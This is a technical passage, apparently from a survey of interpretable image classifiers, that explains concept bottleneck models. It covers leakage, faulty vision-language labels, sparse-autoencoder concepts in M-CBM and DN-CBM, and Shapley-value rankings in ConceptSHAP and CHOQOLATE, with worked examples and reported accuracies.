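A score can also fail to measure its concept even when it contains no hidden extra information. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the images of the actual task. This is narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness, that an explanation agrees with the model's computation. They identify two reasons a concept layer can fail to be faithful in their sense.

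One danger arises when designers train the concept layer on a set of images separate from the task's images. A layer that has learned "striped" from abstract patterns may not recognise a small striped square. The danger grows as the two sets differ more, and designers can measure the difference without any concept labels for the task by training a classifier to tell which set an image comes from. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. A theorem from earlier work limits the concept error on the task to the error on the training set plus half this distance, plus terms that Schmalwasser and colleagues treat as constant or negligible.

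The bound is a weak guarantee because an error rate of 10% adds 0.8 to it, while the error itself can't exceed 1 for concepts scored between 0 and 1. The estimated distance was still useful for comparing image sets, since its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9.

The other cause is systematic error in labels from a vision-language model, such as calling every stretch of water a "boat". Let c̃ be the supplied label, c* the true one and f(x) the backbone's features. For common kinds of training, the layer ends up where it would have with true labels if the average of

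(c̃ − c*) · f(x)

over the task's images is zero for every feature. This holds if the labels are right, or if their mistakes are unrelated to the features. In the "boat" example, the mistakes occur whenever the features for water are active, so they don't average out and the layer learns to detect water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both causes on synthetic pictures of single objects, such as a "red striped square", for which they knew every true concept. They compared the trained head with a fixed one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. Only the trained head can adapt to faulty scores, so a large performance gap between the two indicates that the scores are faulty.

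A concept layer trained on abstract patterns gave high accuracy with the trained head but 21% with the fixed one. Concept predictions stayed accurate when a quarter of the true labels were flipped at random. Labels from CLIP, DINOv3 (another image model) and Grounding DINO gave near-perfect accuracy with the trained head but poor concept predictions. For VLG-CBM with Grounding DINO, the fixed head's accuracy was only slightly above the 1 in 36 expected from guessing.

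Grounding DINO, which learned from natural images, often failed to detect concepts in these pictures of geometric shapes on a white background. Yet the proposed measure of systematic error, the average correlation between label errors and features, was lowest for Grounding DINO, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. By that criterion its labels are the best of the three, but the model trained on them did especially badly with the fixed head. The correlation doesn't show how many labels are wrong, so designers need to measure that too.

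### Remedies and their costs

Using fewer concepts limits how much a head can rebuild. Yan and colleagues trained a small set of vectors to separate the classes, then replaced each vector with the most similar GPT-3 phrase. With 32 phrases for all 200 bird species, they reached 60.3% accuracy, about the same as LaBo with 200 phrases. But the search picks phrases whose vectors help separate the species, whether or not CLIP detects what the phrases describe. Even a single concept can be a disguised class label, as "bird pizza" shows.

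Putting more weight on concept errors during training reduces leakage, but only to a certain level. Parisini and colleagues found that this level was higher for logits than for probabilities. With very large weights, some models failed to learn the task, and leakage rose again in others.

Sequential training keeps the final task from distorting the concept scores, but the head can still learn to use any extra information they contain, as in Label-free CBM. Independent training prevents the head from learning to do this, but the scores it later receives can still carry such information unless the model rounds them to yes or no.

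Yes-or-no concepts with an independently trained head showed almost no leakage by either measure. They reduce accuracy only slightly if the concepts are sufficient for the task. In Park's main experiments, switching from probabilities to yes-or-no values lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on CUB and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. The loss is larger when concepts are missing. A head trained on the true values of only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts classified 84% of the birds correctly, compared with 100% for the full set, and leakage could hide that gap. Rounding also doesn't help when the labels encode the class, since a yes-or-no "bird pizza" would still mean "cardinal".

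Leakage also tends to increase when the head is too simple for the task, because the concept scores then compensate for what the head can't compute. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when they gave a linear head a task that depends on combinations of concepts. More flexible heads can avoid this, but their explanations are harder to read than a list of weights.

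Another approach is to penalise the extra information directly. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2026) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training a score to predict its concept doesn't stop the score from encoding other information. They add an information-bottleneck penalty, which discourages each score from retaining information about the image beyond its concept's value. In the earlier example with two concepts, the penalty would push the scores 0.1 and 0.3 together, because concept 1 is absent in both. The penalty depends on the concept labels, so it can't correct labels that describe the species instead of the photograph. It also can't supply a missing concept, so removing the leaked information may lower accuracy.

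### A correct ranking with the wrong names

In the example with "pizza" and "violin", we could swap the two names, and the list would then start with "violin", but no score, weight or prediction would change. Both lists account for the whole class score, so we can't tell from the model's accuracy or the sum of the contributions which set of names is right, or whether either is.

The first score on the list still contributed most to the class score. But a reader can't conclude that the named property is in the photograph, that the model would have decided differently without it, or that correcting the score by hand will improve the prediction. Someone has to check each name separately, using images in which the concept varies while the species stays the same, such as black terns with dark and white bellies. The highest-scoring images are not enough, because if a "red crest" score has become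 a cardinal detector, they would all show cardinals with red crests.

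## Concepts taken from the network itself: M-CBM

A concept score can also fail to match its name because nothing in the network's features corresponds to that name. Most of the models so far start with a list of names, from annotators or a language model, and then fit a score to each one. De Santis and colleagues reversed the order in March 2026. Their method, M-CBM (Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model), starts with a network that already classifies the images, finds recurring patterns in its features, and then names them.

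### When a list fixed in advance doesn't work

A list of concepts must distinguish the classes to be useful. PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled object parts, has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier given the true concept labels was right only about 12% of the time. Models that pass yes-or-no concepts to the head predicted concepts with 98% accuracy but classes with only 9–10%. Models that pass continuous scores or concept vectors reached 71–75% class accuracy, so most of that accuracy must come from leakage.

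Other lists contain concepts that no model could learn from the data. For ISIC2018, a set of close-up pictures of skin lesions in seven classes, language models proposed "warm to the touch", which a picture can't show, and "medical report", which the pictures don't contain. Gong and colleagues add that the image encoder may have trouble distinguishing even visible concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds concepts

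A network's individual features are poor candidates for concepts because one feature often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has features. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a particular combination of features, called a direction.

A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions. Its encoder turns the feature vector a into a list of unit activations h, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the features from those activations:

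h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E),  â = W_Dᵀh + b_D.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W_E and W_D and the constants b_E and b_D come from training. Each active unit adds its own direction to the rebuilt vector â, multiplied by its activation. Training minimises the average over all training images of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |hⱼ|.

The first term measures the rebuilding error and the second penalises activity. Neither uses concept names or labels.

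Suppose there are two features and three units, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and an image has the features (1.2, 1.6). The activations (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both rebuild these features exactly. The sum in the penalty is 2.8 for the first set and 2 for the second, so training favours using the third unit alone. If many images have features along that direction, the unit becomes a detector for whatever those images have in common, but the formula doesn't guarantee that people would recognise it as a concept.

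### DN-CBM: the units as the bottleneck

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues had already built a bottleneck this way in *Discover-then-Name* (2024). They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features for CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images. CLIP puts images and texts in one space, so they could name each unit after whichever of the 20,000 most common English words had the text vector closest to the unit's direction. Their model, DN-CBM, uses the units' activations as concept scores. Each new classification task reuses the same units and needs only a new linear head.

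With no limit on the number of contributing concepts, DN-CBM reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet using one version of CLIP and 79.5% using a larger one. Linear probes on the same features reached 73.3% and 80.2%.

The names are less reliable. Two units that responded to different kinds of bridge were both named "bridges". When Rao and colleagues removed that word from the vocabulary, the units were renamed "prague" and "lisbon", presumably because both cities have well-known bridges. In a user study, people found the images for a unit less consistent when its direction was further from the closest word, which suggests that some units have no clear meaning.

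Still, editing the units can have sensible effects. Rao and colleagues trained a head on pictures that always showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background. Keeping only the bird-related concepts raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for landbirds on water from 71.3% to 86.6%.

### From units to labelled concepts

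M-CBM works with any backbone, including one trained on the task itself. De Santis and colleagues used a bird classifier for CUB, a skin-lesion classifier for ISIC2018 and a standard ImageNet network. Their autoencoders had 512 units each for CUB and ISIC2018, and 8,192 for ImageNet. A bird photograph activated about 8 units on average, and an ImageNet photograph about 39. No single set of training settings worked for all three datasets, so they adjusted them by hand, partly by looking at the images that activated a sample of units.

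Many units are never active or only very rarely. To decide how many to delete, De Santis and colleagues fed the rebuilt features into the original network's last layer and measured

recovered loss = 1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a)),

where L is the classification loss with rebuilt features, original features or all zeros. A value of 100% means that rebuilding costs nothing, and 0% that it is as bad as deleting the features. They removed the rarest units as long as this measure fell by no more than about one percentage point. It ended at 89% for CUB, 99% for ISIC2018 and 98% for ImageNet.

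Next, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, names each remaining unit. It receives ten images that strongly activate the unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second group are random, and the other half resemble the activating images, which helps GPT-4.1 identify fine details. The prompt forbids class names. The highlighting can be misleading. Some concepts for ordinary moles describe skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 read too much into the highlighted skin around them. Merging nearly identical names left 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for ISIC2018 and 2,648 for ImageNet.

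GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not. Up to 500 come from the images that activate the unit most, and up to 500 from those that don't activate it. Both groups are spread across the classes so that a concept is less likely to simply match a class label. GPT-4.1 labels 25 images at a time, arranged in a grid, alongside a second grid of the 25 images that activate the unit most.

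De Santis and colleagues checked this procedure against the original human labels in CUB, which are noisy. GPT-4.1 agreed with 69.5% of them, compared with 65.9% when it saw the concept's name without example images. Judging one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of labelling for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

The concept layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the frozen backbone's features. It learns from the labelled pairs of images and concepts and ignores the rest:

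L_concept = average of BCE(ẑᵢₖ, zᵢₖ) over labelled pairs (i, k).

Here zᵢₖ is 1 if GPT-4.1 found concept k in image i and 0 if it didn't, ẑᵢₖ is the predicted probability, and BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. The head is a sparse linear layer on the standardised logits, trained with the same elastic-net penalty as the head in Label-free CBM.

### Why the units are not the concept scores

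DN-CBM uses the autoencoder's units directly. De Santis and colleagues chose not to, although it would be simpler, because a unit's name is only a hypothesis about what activates it. Suppose GPT-4.1 names a unit "black mask across eyes", but the unit also responds to dark crowns. In DN-CBM, dark crowns would still raise the mask score, whereas M-CBM's concept layer learns to give dark-crowned birds a lower score if GPT-4.1 labels them as lacking the mask.

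But the new score depends on how GPT-4.1 uses the phrase, not on the pattern in the original network. The concept may be easier to understand, but it is no longer exactly the one the autoencoder found.

### Accuracy with about five concepts

The table shows accuracy in per cent at an NCC of 5, meaning that an average of five concepts accounts for 95% of the absolute contributions to each class score. Most skin lesions in ISIC2018 belong to a few classes, so the balanced figure is the average of the seven per-class accuracies.

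| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ISIC2018, balanced | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 75.37 | 76.15 |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 70.14 | 72.18 |
| VLG-CBM, every image searched | 69.12 | 64.55 | 64.63 | – |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08 | 61.44 | 64.29 | 62.20 |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP | 48.12 | 43.92 | 42.47 | 60.23 |
| DN-CBM, smaller CLIP | 38.21 | 35.38 | 39.85 | 46.71 |

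M-CBM's accuracy was about three points below the original network's on CUB, four on ImageNet and nearly seven on ISIC2018. The comparison with Label-free CBM is the fairest test of the concepts because it used the same backbones as M-CBM. DN-CBM had to use CLIP, which is not specialized for birds or skin lesions, so its low accuracy may reflect the backbone as well as the concepts. The limit of five also hurts DN-CBM especially. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30, its larger version reached 69.98% on ImageNet, slightly above Label-free CBM's 69.08% but below M-CBM's 73.64%.

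Given their results with random words, De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage remains even with this limit.

They also measured how well the concept layer predicts GPT-4.1's labels on test images. M-CBM scored 90% on CUB, against VLG-CBM's 62% on the same ranking measure, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 81% on ISIC2018, against VLG-CBM's 73%, and 89% on ImageNet. The worst tenth of M-CBM's concepts averaged 79%, 67% and 78% on the three datasets, respectively. Each model was tested on its own concepts and labels, and M-CBM's test was probably easier because its positive examples came mostly from images that activate a unit strongly. A high score also doesn't mean that the labels are right.

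Label quality matters a great deal. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, the new model gave many units similar, generic names, and merging left only 1,768 ImageNet concepts. Accuracy fell from 72.18% to 56.76% on ImageNet, below Label-free CBM's, but only to 71.40% on CUB. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the smaller datasets may be more prone to leakage, which would make accuracy on them less sensitive to bad labels.

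### A shrike and a bridegroom

The three methods explained the same photograph of a great grey shrike as follows.

| M-CBM | | Label-free CBM | | DN-CBM, larger CLIP | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black mask across eyes | 4.64 | Black cap and white "eyeline" | 1.51 | Colors | 0.62 |
| Gray body with white underparts | 1.75 | A white breast | 1.48 | Kramer | 0.48 |
| White wingbars on gray wings | 1.60 | White and black coloration | 0.90 | Field | 0.46 |
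| Dark cap with pale cheek | 0.30 | A white face and underparts | 0.11 | Beige | 0.45 |
| Light gray body, black wings | 0.23 | | | Flea | 0.42 |
| All others | 0.00 | All others | 0.00 | All others | 0.05 |

M-CBM and Label-free CBM named the species correctly, with probabilities of 70% and 8%. DN-CBM wrongly chose the scissor-tailed flycatcher, with a probability of 9%. All three lists are nearly complete, but only those from M-CBM and Label-free CBM describe a bird. "Kramer" and "flea" in DN-CBM's list may be the closest words to patterns that CLIP does represent, but a reader can't tell what those patterns are. M-CBM's list still has two overlapping entries about a gray body, because De Santis and colleagues merged only almost identical names.

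A readable list of concepts can also show that a model relies on something other than the object it is classifying. For an ImageNet photograph of a bridegroom, the largest contribution in M-CBM, 4.07, came from "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet". That concept and "wedding dress bodice and upper skirt" together made up 55% of the class score, compared with 17% for the man's suit. The prediction was correct, but most of that evidence would be missing from a photograph of a groom alone.

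### A skin lesion mistaken for carcinoma

For one ISIC2018 image, M-CBM gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", a pattern that was not there, and predicted basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. When De Santis and colleagues set that score to zero, the prediction changed to the correct class.

Setting a concept's score to zero in a linear head removes that concept's contributions, so the prediction could change only because the concept contributed more than carcinoma's lead over the correct class. For example, if carcinoma led by 2 points and the false detection added 3 to that lead, removing it would leave the correct class ahead by 1.

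For M-CBM, zeroing a concept's score is a real test of the explanation, since the head uses that score to make its prediction. A changed prediction doesn't show that the concept was the only cause, however. In the invented example, removing any other concept that added more than 2 points to the lead would also have changed the prediction. The test also doesn't explain why the nest score was high. The concept layer computes that score from the backbone's features, and the list doesn't show what in the picture produced them. A hair or the lesion's colour might have raised the score. According to De Santis and colleagues, all concept bottleneck models share this limit, because the step from image to concepts is opaque even though the last step is interpretable, and there is no systematic way to check whether a concept rests on a spurious correlation.

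The test provides even less evidence about the original skin-lesion network. M-CBM shares that network's backbone but replaces its last layer with a new concept layer and head. The head was trained on the correct diagnoses, not on the original network's predictions. De Santis and colleagues compare the two models' overall accuracy but not their predictions for individual images. With accuracies of 79.37% and 72.75%, the two could agree on anywhere from 52% to 93% of the images. The original network may have classified this lesion correctly, or made the same mistake for a different reason.

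A more direct test would subtract the autoencoder unit's contribution from the features and run the original last layer on the result. That would show how much the original network depends on the unit, although GPT-4.1's name for it could still be wrong. In AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues stay closer to the original predictions by choosing units that reproduce a teacher network's outputs. They point out that such a bottleneck also copies the teacher's shortcuts and can't include a concept the autoencoder failed to find.

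### Would another autoencoder find the same concepts?

Autoencoders miss many concepts. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 units on CLIP's features for ImageNet and compared it with two lists of ImageNet-related concepts. The autoencoder had no unit for 27% of the concepts on one list and 45% on the other. Only 19% of its units were above average in both how well they matched a named concept and how reliably changing them steered another model's output towards it.

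Good rebuilding is also weak evidence that the units are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial features from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. In a language model, autoencoders with parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. These autoencoders had 32 times as many units as features. M-CBM's had at most four times as many, so its units may be more reliable.

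The units also depend on the random numbers used at the start of training. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a similarity of only about 0.5 between the directions that different runs found in the image model DINOv2. It proposes a more stable design, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the reported improvement to starting every run from the same directions. In language models, however, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that a large set of units reappeared from run to run. A smaller set didn't, though its units could still have plausible explanations.

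M-CBM's published results don't show how much this affects its explanations. De Santis and colleagues trained each model three times, and accuracy with five concepts varied by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points, but all three runs used the same concept labels. A new autoencoder could produce different concepts, and so a different ranked list for the same shrike, with similar accuracy.

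## Shapley values for concepts: ConceptSHAP and CHOQOLATE

M-CBM finds its concepts in a trained network but replaces the network's last layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, kept the whole network and measured how much of its accuracy a small set of concepts could reproduce. They divided the credit among the concepts using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's joint earnings among its players. The resulting ranking, ConceptSHAP, accounts for what concepts do in combination, which a ranking by weight can't. But it gives each concept a single number for its part in all those combinations, and very different rules can produce the same numbers.

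### How complete is a set of concepts?

Yeh and colleagues split the network at an intermediate layer. The first part turns patches of an image into activations, and the second turns those activations into a prediction. A concept is a direction in the space of activations. Its score for a patch is how strongly the patch's activations point in that direction, and scores below a threshold are set to zero.

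To test a set of concepts, they keep only these scores, train a small network to rebuild the activations from them, and run the unchanged second part on the result. The set's completeness is

η = (accuracy using the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance).

If the original network is right 90% of the time, chance is 50% and the concepts give 80%, then η is 0.75.

Both accuracies are measured against the correct labels. As with M-CBM, similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same predictions, so a set of concepts with a completeness of 1 might not reproduce the network's decisions. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) instead measure how well the concepts recover the original network's outputs.

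Yeh and colleagues also learn the directions during training. They adjust each direction to make the correct class as probable as possible, while keeping it close to its best-matching patches and different from the other directions. Like UCBM's concepts, the directions have no names, so people have to interpret them by looking at those patches.

Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts, and dividing it among them can be difficult. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, each of m concepts is present half the time, independently of the others, and the class depends on whether the number present is odd. Any m − 1 of the concepts predict the class no better than guessing, so their completeness is 0, while all m together have a completeness of 1. If we credit each concept with what it achieves alone, they all get 0. Crediting each with what the full set loses without it gives them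 all 1, so the credits add up to m instead of 1.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value avoids choosing between these two extremes. We add the concepts one at a time in some order, credit each with the increase in completeness when it joins, and average over all possible orders. For concept i,

sᵢ = Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before i. In the odd-number example, only the last concept to join raises the score. Each concept comes last in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m.

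This is the only way of assigning credit that has four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the completeness of the full set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if two completeness scores are added together, each concept's values add up too.

The same averaging works for a class score if "leaving out" a concept means setting its score to zero. Kůr and colleagues show that the order makes no difference in a linear head, so a concept's Shapley value is its contribution to the class score. For the head that multiplied scores of 2 and 1, the first concept added contributes nothing and the second contributes 2. Averaged over both orders, each concept has a Shapley value of 1. These values add up to the output, unlike the effects of removing each concept separately.

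Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the completeness of every subset of concepts. For a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal, Yeh and colleagues found 53 concepts, which have about 9 quadrillion subsets, so they estimated the values by regression. They also ranked concepts for each class by measuring completeness only on that class's images. Grass ranked among the top concepts for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, presumably because photographs of these animals often include grass.

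### Four concepts in film reviews

Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. To check the concepts, they added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review and recorded the average prediction, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. The average was 0.516 with nothing added and 0.498 with five random sentences added.

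| Concept | Typical words | ConceptSHAP | Prediction after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Adding phrases for concept 1 changed the prediction far more than adding phrases for concept 2, although concept 2 ranks higher. Concept 4 ranks last but had the second-largest effect. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 picks up mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. That would make concept 2 more useful for accuracy across the whole collection, even though its phrases affect each review less.

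The four values add up to 0.90, while exact Shapley values would add up to 0.97. The gap may come from estimating the values by regression.

### What the tests measured

Yeh and colleagues also made artificial images in which each of 15 shapes appears half the time. Every image has 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend on only five of the shapes through rules such as "shape 2 or shape 5". A network trained on 48,000 of these images predicted the labels with 99.9% accuracy.

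Twenty graduate students then looked at the ten best-matching patches for each discovered concept and picked the shape the patches had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with Yeh and colleagues' method, compared with averages of 2.75 to 3.875 for four other ways of finding concepts.

In a second study, ten people saw four patches from animal photographs for each concept and chose which of three further patches belonged with them. They were right 73% of the time for this method, 60% for clusters of similar patches and 27% for principal components, a standard way of summarising data. With three concepts per method, each percentage is out of 30 answers, so the lead over clustering is only four answers (22 against 18).

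Both studies tested whether people could recognise the concepts, without asking them to use the ConceptSHAP values or work out how the concepts determine a label. For example, a student who identified all five shapes would still not know which labels use "or".

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested how well ConceptSHAP and other methods rank concepts for text classifiers. They specified how concepts such as a patient's symptoms depend on each other and had GPT-4o write texts to match. They then changed one concept, had the text rewritten and measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. For one disease classifier, light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness had the largest effects. ConceptSHAP's top three were dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness. For a classifier that predicts violence against nurses, ConceptSHAP also found one of the true top three. A method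 that compares each text with similar texts found all three for the disease classifier and two for the other.

Toker and colleagues used concept directions trained on labelled examples, so their work doesn't test the concepts that Yeh and colleagues' method would have found. Changing one concept could also change others that depend on it, and completeness doesn't measure these effects.

### Both needed, or either one enough

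Even exact Shapley values don't show how concepts combine. Suppose a model outputs 1 for "cardinal" or 0 for "not cardinal", and the photograph shows both a red crest and a black mask. Each concept gets a Shapley value of 1/2 whether the model needs both concepts or either one is enough.

| Concepts included | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Red crest | 0 | 1 |
| Black mask | 0 | 1 |
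| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the prediction requires both concepts, the second one added gets all the credit, and if either is enough, the first one does. Each concept comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 under both rules. But covering the bird's crest would change the prediction only under the first rule.

If x and y are 1 when their concepts are present and 0 when they are absent, "both needed" is xy and "either suffices" is x + y − xy. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the concepts in it. Each concept therefore gets half of xy under the first rule, and its own term minus half of xy under the second.

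ConceptSHAP loses the distinction even earlier, because completeness depends on knowing whether a concept is present, and learning that it is absent can be just as informative. Three of the labels in the artificial images show this. The table gives the best possible accuracy when neither, one or both of the relevant shapes are known. The last column gives the results of applying ConceptSHAP to each label separately, with the accuracy for "neither known" as chance.

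| Label is "yes" if the image contains | Neither known | One known | Both known | ConceptSHAP of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of shapes 2 and 5 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 1/2 |
| Neither of shapes 3 and 5 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 1/2 |
| Exactly one of shapes 4 and 5 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 1/2 |

The completeness scores are 0, 0 and 1 for all three labels, so no way of dividing them up could separate the rules.

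When inputs interact, their Shapley values can also hide differences in how much a small change to each input would affect the output. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where each input averages 0 and is currently 1. All three inputs get a Shapley value of 1, but a small change to x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of the same small change to x₁.

A concept with a high Shapley value doesn't necessarily belong on the best short list either. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), x₁ affects x₂, which affects x₃, which determines the outcome apart from noise. Once x₃ is known, the other two add nothing, yet averaging over all six orderings of the features gives x₁ a value of 1/3 and x₂ a value of 5/6, out of a total of 3. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can even get a larger value than a relevant one.

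### Adding a number for each pair

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, note that attributions such as Shapley values "don't reveal the logic of the network beyond base feature importance". They describe a measure for pairs:

value of both − value of the first − value of the second + value of neither.

For the cardinal, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if the model needs both concepts, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either suffices. It is 0 if the concepts don't interact. With more than two concepts, the result depends on which others are already present, so the Shapley interaction index averages it over the possible sets of other concepts.

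The average can also hide an interaction. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a majority vote, where a class is predicted if at least two of three concepts are present. For any pair of concepts, the measure is 1 when the third is absent, because both are required, and −1 when the third is present, because either is enough. The index averages these to 0, as if the pair didn't interact.

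According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), including interactions among concepts in groups of every size gives an exact breakdown of the output. But ten concepts form 1,023 groups, each with its own value, so the explanation would no longer be a short list.

### A head with "both" and "either" terms

*CHOQOLATE* makes pairwise interactions part of the model. Instead of a linear head on its rescaled CLIP similarities, it uses 2-additive Choquet integrals, which come from research on decisions with several criteria. One such integral combines the scores u₁, …, uₚ as

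C(u) = Σ aⱼuⱼ + Σ [bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ)],

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1.

The minimum of two scores is high only if both are high, so b is the weight for "both needed". The maximum is high if at least one is, so c is the weight for "either suffices". The Shapley value of concept j has a simple formula:

Shap(j) = aⱼ + ½ Σ (bⱼₗ + cⱼₗ),

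summed over the other concepts l. Because it adds b and c together, it treats the two kinds of interaction alike. Here are three integrals of two concepts:

| Rule | Non-zero weights | Output for scores 0.9 and 0.1 | Output for scores 0.5 and 0.5 | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | b = 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Average | a₁ = a₂ = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Either suffices | c = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

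We can work out exactly what the Shapley values leave out. The minimum of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them, and the maximum is their average plus half the gap. Substituting these into the integral gives

C(u) = Σ Shap(j)·uⱼ − ½ Σ (bⱼₗ − cⱼₗ)·|uⱼ − uₗ|.

The first sum is a weighted average that requires only the Shapley values, while the second requires b − c for every pair. The second sum is zero when all the scores are equal, which is why the three rules agree at 0.5 and 0.5, and it grows as the scores move apart. A reader who has only the Shapley values has to treat every rule as an average, and needs all the weights to calculate the output for every photograph.

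The separate values of b and c can mislead, however. Setting both to 1/2 gives the same outputs as the plain average, because the minimum and maximum of two numbers add up to their sum. Only the difference b − c shows whether a pair interacts and in which direction. A single integral limited to pairwise interactions also can't represent the rule "any two of three", which needs a term for all three concepts together.

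### Eight nodes for every task

CHOQOLATE uses two layers of these integrals. The first combines the concepts into eight values, called nodes, and the second combines the nodes into class scores. The explanation is a word cloud for each node, in which a concept's size represents its Shapley value. The clouds are the same for every photograph. They describe nodes, so understanding a class also requires knowing how the second layer combines the nodes.

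The design relies on CLIP's difficulty in separating related concepts. CLIP can give "tail" a high score for a picture that shows only a cat's face. The model groups concepts whose scores rise and fall together rather than correcting each score. Among the nodes for telling cats, dogs and cars apart, one combined "ear", "muzzle" and "torso", and another combined "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine".

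The table compares its accuracy with the best of four rival methods, all limited to eight values and averaged over 20 runs.

| Task | Classes | Concepts | CHOQOLATE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, dogs and cars | 3 | 39 | 95.12% | 96.70% |
| Architectural styles | 4 | 15 | 68.94% | 58.12% |
| Kinds of place (COCO) | 6 | 80 | 64.15% | 56.93% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 200 | 226 | 34.20% | 35.84% |

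Accuracy on birds is low for every method because eight numbers have to separate 200 species. (Label-free CBM, which has no such limit, was more than twice as accurate.) The best rival's accuracy varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.26 points compared with 1.56 for CHOQOLATE. In a separate experiment on subsets of the bird data, CHOQOLATE's accuracy was 88.47% with 20 species and 54.56% with all 200. The paper doesn't explain why 54.56% is so much higher than 34.20%, although both are supposed to come from the standard settings.

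Within each node, a few concepts hold most of the Shapley value. On a concentration scale where 0 is an equal split and 1 is a single concept holding everything, CHOQOLATE scored between 0.70 and 0.98 on the four tasks, and no other method tested scored above 0.49. This concentration makes the word clouds easier to read. But the training method exaggerates early differences, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight itself. In one COCO node, "train" gained a large share early, related concepts gained share later, and the shares of the rest fell to almost zero. A concept may therefore rank low only because it fell behind early in training.

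The min and max terms seem to matter less than the constraint on the weights. On COCO, adding the min and max terms to a version with single weights left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing the constraint that weights be positive and sum to 1 lowered accuracy from 64.93% to 56.90%. Perhaps recognising kinds of place rarely depends on "both" or "either" rules, in which case the Shapley values would lose little there.

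Reading all the weights is impractical. A node with p concepts has p² weights, which is 51,076 for the bird model's 226 concepts and would be 100 million for LaBo's 10,000 phrases.

### Removing background concepts

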